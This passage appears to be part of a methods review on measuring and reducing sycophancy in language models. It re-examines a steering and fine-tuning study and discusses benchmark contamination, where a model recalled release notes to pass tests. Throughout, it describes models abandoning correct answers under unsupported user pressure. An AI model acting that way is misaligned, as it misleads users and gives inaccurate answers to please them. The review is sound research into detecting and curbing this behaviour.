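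The flawed tests and the models' exposure to the original fixes made each other worse. A model fails a flawed test if it solves the stated problem in its own way, but can pass by remembering the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them it referred in its reasoning to the release notes that introduced the required parameter.

The audit shows that evaluators can't assume a public release is new to a current model, but it doesn't show how much exposure inflated any model's score. The questioner had access to the answers, and OpenAI gives examples of recall without estimating how common it is. OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases. In a later post on coding evaluations, OpenAI reported that it had also audited SWE-bench Pro and that the best pass rate on the set's 731 public tasks had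 risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better models may account for much of that rise, so the scores alone aren't evidence of exposure.

In a steering study, the unmodified and steered models were trained on the same pages, so some of the effect of exposure cancels when the researcher compares them. But the model tends to answer memorised questions correctly, which makes them more likely to be eligible, and it may be less likely to change those answers than ones it worked out. The measured sycophancy rate would then underestimate the rate on unfamiliar questions, and the measured effect of steering could be too large or too small. The researcher can check by writing a few hundred new questions of the same kind and comparing the rates.

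### Halving an official test release

*Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (Nandakishore, September 2026) tried two ways to work around a model's exposure to its training data. The study tested a small model that reads a business document, such as an invoice, and answers five fixed questions about it with a probability for each option. To calibrate the model's probabilities, Nandakishore fitted a correction to its confidence. He also fitted a threshold above which to accept its answers, aiming for at most 10% errors among the accepted ones.

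The dataset has 1,200 training cases and 400 test cases. The released model had trained on all 1,200, so Nandakishore divided the test release in half, with equal numbers from each of its four document types, and kept the five questions about each case together. Separately, Nandakishore retrained the model from its base version on 960 training cases, fitted the correction and the threshold on the other 240, and tested the result once on all 400 test cases.

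| | Released model, halved test release | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases for fitting | 200 test cases | 240 training cases |
| Cases for testing | 200 test cases | 400 test cases |
| Errors among accepted answers, fitting cases | 9.2% | 8.7% |
| Errors among accepted answers, test cases | 14.0% | 10.3% |
| 95% interval for the test figure | 11.4% to 16.9% | 8.6% to 12.4% |

The released model clearly missed the 10% target on new cases. Nandakishore also counts the retrained model as a failure, following the rule set in advance, but that model's interval includes 10%, so its miss could be due to chance.

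A later analysis traced the first failure to using the same 200 cases for two jobs. Nandakishore's selection rule had picked a flexible correction that partly learned which of those answers were wrong and lowered their confidence, so the threshold looked safer than it was. A correction with only one adjustable number, combined with a threshold of 0.75, gave error rates of 9.4% on the fitting half and 10.0% on the other half.

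When Nandakishore fitted the retrained model's confidence correction on answers from its own training data, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the test cases was 8.7 points. Fitting the same kind of correction on the 240 unseen cases gave a gap of 2.4 points. The model's confidence is unusually high on material it has trained on, so a correction based on that material doesn't suit new cases. For the released model, splitting the test release in half was therefore better than fitting the correction on training cases.

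Halving the release supports a claim about the model that people can download, but leaves only 200 cases to test it. Retraining gives a cleaner test on twice as many cases, but the claim is then about the training recipe, because the retrained model has different weights. Most steering studies are in the first situation, because they are about an existing model that the researchers usually can't retrain.

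The test cases weren't completely new to Nandakishore in either track. Before fixing the analysis plan, Nandakishore had run the released model on all 400 cases to reproduce its published accuracy, and the results influenced some of the later questions. That run, which the study discloses, involved no fitting, so its effect on the error rates is probably small.

Both tracks also use the dataset's labels, which another language model produced. The released model matched these labels 76.7% of the time. According to the dataset's makers, a fresh answer from the labelling model matches its other answers only 73.5% of the time, and they regard scores much above 75% as a sign that a model has learned the labeller's quirks. Nandakishore also wrote 120 new claims about 24 invented documents of the same four types and asked the released model whether each claim was true. It was right 61.7% of the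 time, compared with 85.8% on the benchmark's own yes-or-no questions. Neither way of dividing the official releases could have revealed this drop, though not all of it is due to unfamiliar material, because the new task was also somewhat different.

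## One sycophancy study re-examined with its split sizes

Ma and colleagues' August 2026 sycophancy study involves most of the choices described so far. They fitted directions and ranked components on calibration splits, reported changes on test splits, counted only eligible items and reused one dataset's official releases. Their main claim is that making a model resist unfounded objections often makes it worse at accepting good evidence. Some of their results support this claim much better than others, mainly because a few rates were measured on about 40 questions and others on several hundred.

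The study tested Llama-3.1, Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and Qwen3, open models with roughly three to eight billion parameters. It measured unsupported yielding as how often a model dropped a correct first answer after an objection that gave no reason. It measured rational updating as how often a model switched from a wrong first answer to the right one after seeing evidence. For example, a model that doesn't know what Magdeburg is the capital of gets a short text stating that Magdeburg is the capital of Saxony-Anhalt. The study reports two updating scores for each model and dataset.

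| Dataset | Task | Calibration items | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | choose one of four answers | 484 | 120 |
| PopQA | give a short answer | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| EX-FEVER | judge whether a claim is true | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| AQuA | choose one of five answers | 254 | 247 |

The 604 TruthfulQA questions are split 80/20. For AQuA, the calibration items are the official validation release and the test items are the official test release, minus a few problems whose answer options didn't fit the format. All four models use the same splits, which makes them easier to compare, but an unusual draw of 120 TruthfulQA questions would affect all four.

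Ma and colleagues trained the models on the calibration items in two ways: direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and ordinary fine-tuning, which uses only the preferred responses. Each method had three versions, aimed at less yielding, more updating or both. The paper lists one training set per model and aim, so the 48 results for each method probably come from only twelve trained copies, each tested on four datasets.

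In the TruthfulQA setup, a language model wrote the evidence used for the training pairs, attributions and directions, based on the verified answer. The reported evaluations use text from Wikipedia instead. This makes the test stricter, because a trained model can't score well just by recognising the style of the evidence it saw in training.

### Working out the denominators

Many of the study's results are percentages, and multiplying a model's accuracy by the size of the split gives the number of eligible items behind them. For example, Llama-3.1's yielding rate of 60.1% on PopQA is based on 351 questions. The counts calculated in this section come from rounded percentages, so they are worth checking against item-level data before relying on them.

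Qwen3's yielding rate on AQuA is higher, at 67.3% (33 of 49 problems). With so few problems, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 53% to 79%, so there's no good evidence that Qwen3 yields more on AQuA than Llama-3.1 does on PopQA.

The 49 problems are also about 19% of the 254 in the split, and guessing among five options would get 20% right. Most of Qwen3's correct answers on AQuA may therefore be lucky guesses, and a model that drops a guess after an objection is not giving up an answer it had worked out. The attributions and the direction for yielding on AQuA are also based on these few problems.

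The study measured both baseline rates on the calibration split and the reported changes on the test split. The baselines are still fair estimates, because nobody had fitted the unmodified models to either split. But adding a change to a baseline doesn't give the rate after training, because the two were measured on different questions. With 351 eligible PopQA questions in each split, Llama-3.1's baseline could easily differ by up to seven points between them.

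### Steering changed a handful of answers

Ma and colleagues tested steering only on TruthfulQA, where they could score each candidate answer by its likelihood. They steered one layer, the top 50 attention heads or the top 50 neurons, and aimed to change yielding, updating or both. This gives nine settings per model. They then repeated all nine after removing from each direction the part that points along the other one:

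$$v_y^{\perp} = v_y - \frac{v_y \cdot v_u}{\lVert v_u\rVert^2}\,v_u.$$

Here $v_y$ is the yielding direction and $v_u$ is the updating direction. They call this orthogonalizing and hoped it would reduce yielding without reducing updating.

For Llama-3.1, the published changes in yielding are all multiples of 1.9 points, such as −3.8, −5.7 and −9.4. That fits 53 eligible questions, since one question in 53 is 1.9%. The changes in updating are multiples of 1.5 points, which fits 67 questions, and 53 plus 67 is 120. The same reasoning works for the other models. In questions, the best settings that Ma and colleagues highlight did the following:

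| Model | What they steered | Fewer correct answers dropped | More wrong answers corrected (two scores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | attention heads | 5 of 53 | 3 and 1 of 67 |
| Llama-3.2 | one layer | 2 of 45 | 1 and 1 of 75 |
| Gemma-3 | attention heads | 4 of 39 | 5 and 8 of 81 |
| Qwen3 | neurons | 0 of 42 | 1 and 1 of 78 |

Llama-3.1's 9.4-point fall in yielding therefore amounts to a difference of five questions. Even if steering stopped the model from yielding on five questions and didn't make it yield on any new ones, the two-sided exact p-value would be 0.06, without correcting for this being the best of 18 settings. If Ma and colleagues also chose the strength and sign of the steering by its effect on the test questions, there was even more selection to correct for.

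Gemma's result is the most promising. If the eight extra corrections came with no losses, the exact p-value would be 0.008, or 0.14 after a Bonferroni correction for 18 settings. Steering the same heads with orthogonalized directions gained seven questions on the same score, so the result doesn't depend on small changes to the direction. However, both tests used the same 81 questions, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

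The effect of orthogonalizing is also uncertain. Ma and colleagues call a setting selective if it doesn't increase yielding and improves both updating scores. Orthogonalizing raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 out of 36. Eight settings became selective and three stopped being selective, which would give an exact p-value of 0.23 if the settings were independent. Six of the ten selective settings improved each updating score by exactly one question.

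Ma and colleagues call this work preliminary, present the best settings as an upper bound and describe the gains as modest. They also publish all 72 results, which are needed to reconstruct these counts.

At a yielding rate of 50%, splitting the 604 questions evenly would have reduced the margin of error for Llama-3.1 from 13.5 percentage points to 8.5. Cross-fitting would have used all 604 questions.

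### Counting results by their sign

Ma and colleagues summarise the training results by counting how often each kind of training achieved its aim and how often it caused a trade-off. Training against yielding achieves its aim if the yielding rate falls by any amount. It counts as causing a trade-off if at least one of the two updating scores also falls by any amount.

Ordinary fine-tuning against yielding achieved its aim in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Nine of the 13 were trade-offs, meaning that at least one of the two updating scores fell. If training had no effect on updating, each score would be about equally likely to rise or fall. The chance that at least one fell would then be 75% if the two scores moved independently and 50% if they always moved together. Nine of 13 is 69%, which is between those figures, so this count is no evidence of a trade-off.

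Some entries in these counts depend on tiny changes. Fine-tuning for more updating produced nine trade-offs, and in one (Llama-3.1 on EX-FEVER) the change in yielding rounds to 0.0 points. When Ma and colleagues used DPO to train Qwen3 for both aims at once, its only success depended on a 0.3-point fall in yielding, or about two items. With ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3 had three such successes, one of which also depended on a 0.3-point fall.

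The sizes of the changes are better evidence. DPO lowered Llama-3.1's updating on EX-FEVER by 53.7 points. Even if only 100 of the 1,000 test claims had been eligible, the margin of error would be at most about 14 points, so chance can't explain the drop. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2 not to yield lowered its two updating scores on EX-FEVER by 30.4 and 13.9 points, and the larger drop would also exceed that margin.

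The results were quite different on PopQA, where fine-tuning against yielding reduced it by 29.7 points for Llama-3.1, 21.7 for Llama-3.2 and 19.4 for Gemma-3. The three models' updating scores changed by no more than 2.8 points in either direction.

One possible reason is that EX-FEVER has only two answers, so a model that simply becomes reluctant to switch will show both behaviours less often. On PopQA, the evidence is a paragraph that usually contains the answer, which the model can copy. Ma and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but giving the EX-FEVER claims more than two possible answers would be an easy way to check it.

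After fine-tuning for both aims, yielding fell and both updating scores rose in nine of the 16 combinations, compared with the two to four expected by chance alone. This suggests that training can improve both behaviours at once rather than trading one off against the other. The 16 results share questions and trained copies, so a simple p-value can't be calculated for this comparison.

### When training changes which questions count

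Training usually changes some of a model's first answers, which moves those questions between the yielding rate and the updating rate. The paired formula then no longer applies directly.

The TruthfulQA results are small enough to show this in detail. After ordinary fine-tuning against yielding, Llama-3.1's accuracy on the test split fell by 5.8 points. That is seven of 120 questions, so the number eligible for yielding went from 53 to 46. The yielding rate fell by 34.4 points, and the only counts that fit are 24 of 53 before training and 5 of 46 after it. The other models can be worked out in the same way by combining the results for the three training aims:

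| Model | Dropped before | Dropped after | Fall in points | Approximate margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 24 of 53 | 5 of 46 | 34.4 | 16 |
| Llama-3.2 | 26 of 44 | 15 of 41 | 22.5 | 21 |
| Gemma-3 | 20 of 40 | 8 of 44 | 31.8 | 19 |
| Qwen3 | 7 of 42 | 5 of 43 | 5.0 | 15 |

For Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3, the number of eligible questions before training differs by one from the steering test, perhaps because of a small difference between runs. The margins are probably too wide, because they treat the two groups of questions as separate samples when most of the questions are the same. The falls for Llama-3.1 and Gemma-3 are clearly real, the fall for Llama-3.2 is probably real, and the fall for Qwen3 is a difference of two questions.

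Llama-3.1's updating scores fell by 1.7 and 1.8 points after the same training, so this result is a trade-off under Ma and colleagues' rule. By the reconstructed counts, the model corrected 12 wrong answers on the first score and 13 on the second, both before and after training. The rates fell only because the number of answers it initially got wrong rose from 67 to 74. That rise is a loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show that the model became less responsive to evidence.

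The same thing could happen on a larger scale with EX-FEVER. Suppose a model first gets 300 of 1,000 claims wrong and corrects 240 of them, or 80%, when it sees the evidence. Training then makes it get another 140 wrong, and it corrects none of those. The updating rate falls to 240 of 440, or 55%, although the model's answers on the original 300 claims haven't changed.

Llama-3.1's accuracy on EX-FEVER fell by 14.0 points, or 140 claims, after fine-tuning against yielding. Its updating scores fell by 9.5 and 9.9 points, and new wrong answers could fully explain both drops. New wrong answers are much less likely to explain the 53.7-point drop after DPO, because in the example the model would have to get more than 600 additional claims wrong to lose that much.

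One solution is to fix the list of eligible questions in advance. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) kept only the questions that the unmodified model had answered correctly and scored every method on that list, so each comparison between methods is paired. The study chose settings on 100 development questions and tested on 300 others.

A fixed list also has a drawback: the trained model will no longer answer some of the questions correctly, so it has no correct answer to drop on those. It would be clearer to report the change on questions that both versions of the model first answered correctly, along with the number of questions that only one version got right. Readers could then distinguish changes in firmness from changes in knowledge.

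### Do the same neurons drive both behaviours?

Ma and colleagues propose that the trade-off arises because yielding and updating use many of the same parts of the model. They ranked neurons by attribution for each behaviour and compared the top 50. On TruthfulQA, the overlap ranged from 32 neurons in Qwen3 to 45 in Gemma-3. For attention heads, it ranged from 26 to 35 of 50.

They also tested whether the neurons have a causal effect. On PopQA, they took an ordinary run of the model and replaced the activations of the top-ranked components with their values from a run with pressure or evidence. Replacing 5,000 components reproduced 63% to 85% of the shift that the pressure or evidence had caused, while replacing random components had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the lists contain relevant components, but weaker evidence about the top 50 alone. At 5,000 neurons, the overlap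 on TruthfulQA was also lower, at 34% to 59%.

These overlaps are far larger than chance would produce, but only a split-half check would show whether the lists differ by more than sampling noise. For Llama-3.1, the yielding and updating lists share 35 of 50 neurons. If two yielding lists made from separate groups of questions also shared only about 35, there would be no evidence that the two behaviours use different neurons. If the two yielding lists shared 48, most of the 15-neuron difference between yielding and updating would be real. Each group would need to be about as large as those behind the published lists, because smaller groups give noisier rankings.

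In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) ran this kind of comparison for individual weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They set aside the weights that matter most for ordinary tasks, then looked for the 1,000 others whose removal should most reduce sycophantic answers. They repeated the search with new examples, and then with examples in which the model follows a reliable source instead of the user.

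| Lists compared | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, with new examples | 84.7% | 69.9% |
| Sycophancy and following a reliable source | 38.8% | 30.2% |
| Sycophancy and recalling facts | 1.0% | 0.7% |

The overlap between the two behaviours is far above the figure for recalling facts, so they share something specific. But it's less than half the figure for the same behaviour on new examples, so they also differ. This supports a weaker version of Ma and colleagues' claim, in which the two behaviours share only part of their mechanism.

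The percentages aren't directly comparable with Ma and colleagues' because theirs are of neurons, each of which has thousands of weights. Unlike Ma and colleagues, Shapira and colleagues also excluded some weights that matter for answering questions in general. In three of Ma and colleagues' four models, the top neurons were most concentrated in the final layer, where a neuron can affect the choice of answer directly. Some of the shared neurons might therefore appear on a list made for any change of answer. A list for an unrelated task, like the fact-recall list, would help settle this.

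Ma and colleagues ranked neurons by the absolute size of their attributions, so two behaviours can also "share" a neuron that affects them in opposite ways. They could easily report how many of the shared neurons have attributions with the same sign for both behaviours.

### How alike are the two directions?

The yielding and updating directions are also similar. Their cosine, averaged over layers, ranges from 0.40 to 0.84 across the 16 combinations of model and dataset. The highest value is for Qwen3 on AQuA, where the yielding direction is estimated from only about 49 problems. Sampling noise probably didn't cause this high value, because the two directions come from different problems and independent errors usually lower a cosine.

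A more serious problem is that both directions are measured from the same baseline, the activations without any feedback. If any second message from a user causes some of the same shift in activations, that shift will be part of both directions and raise their cosine similarity. Building a third direction from a neutral message, such as one that thanks the model and asks it to repeat its answer, would show how much of the similarity comes from this shared shift.

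Zero isn't a safe baseline for a cosine either. In *Room to Reconsider*, Ook Lee (2026) compared the direction for dropping right answers with the direction for correcting wrong ones, and at first found a cosine of 0.785. Lee withdrew the measurement because the cosine was still between 0.6 and 0.9 with shuffled labels. Activation coordinates are strongly correlated, so even unrelated averages can point in similar directions.

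Lee's directions come from comparing groups of questions, while Ma and colleagues compared the same question with and without feedback, so 0.6 to 0.9 isn't the chance level for the study by Ma and colleagues. But that range still shows that a cosine of 0.6 needs a control before it counts as evidence of a shared mechanism.

### Does the trade-off appear elsewhere?

Shapira and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a different method. In a version of Llama-3.1, one of their two models, zeroing the 1,000 weights they had linked to sycophancy reduced how often the model gave in to the user on new questions from 57.4% to 37.5%. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size left the rate at 57.4%. Zeroing the sycophancy weights also made the model less responsive to good information. When it was wrong and a reliable source gave the right answer, its shift towards that answer fell from 6.14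 to 2.86 on a log-odds scale. They had used no examples of reliable sources to find the weights, so this is stronger evidence of a link than an overlap between lists.

The pattern also appeared across commercial models. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. For suggestions from a credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%.

Lee's other experiments suggest that the trade-off may depend on how much a model can write before it answers. Lee asked Qwen3-4B 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then expressed doubt about its answers without giving evidence. With replies of up to 96 tokens, the model dropped 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it dropped 13.6% and corrected 43.2%, so the correction rate rose far more than the rate of dropped right answers.

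When Lee steered the same model and made it answer immediately, one setting reduced dropped answers from 6.1% to zero but cut corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%. Ma and colleagues' steering test also gave the model no chance to reason, because they scored fixed answers by likelihood. The trade-off might be weaker in ordinary use, where models can write full replies. Lee's test is slightly different, though, because the model has to find the error without help to correct a mistake after a bare "are you sure?"

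Two other studies report improving both behaviours. In one, He and colleagues reduced a model's attention to the parts of a prompt that apply pressure and increased its attention to the parts that give information. In their hardest test, the user insists on one wrong answer while a passage supports a different answer. For Qwen3.5-9B, the method raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 44.0% to 58.2% and lowered the share that followed the user from 22.5% to 5.5%. These percentages are consistent with 182 eligible questions, with answers that followed the passage rising from 80 to 106 and answers that followed the user falling from 41 to 10. Both changes are larger than the margin of error for an unpaired comparison.

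Mohsin (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, trained five models with separate rewards for resisting pressure and for using evidence, and reported improvements on every measure. If these results hold up, the trade-off is a weakness of particular methods that others can avoid. Ma and colleagues' own successes with joint fine-tuning support the same conclusion.

Ma et al. acknowledge that they showed models only evidence supporting the correct answer, so a model that believed every passage would get a perfect updating score. Sinha (2026) tested both correct and incorrect suggestions in *SycoBench-600* and found that a model willing to update isn't necessarily selective about what it accepts. The conflict tests in He et al. have the opposite limitation from Ma et al., because the passages are false by design and a model scores well by following them. Neither Ma et al. nor He et al. can tell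 whether a model accepts good evidence because it is good. Testing that would take true and misleading passages about the same questions.
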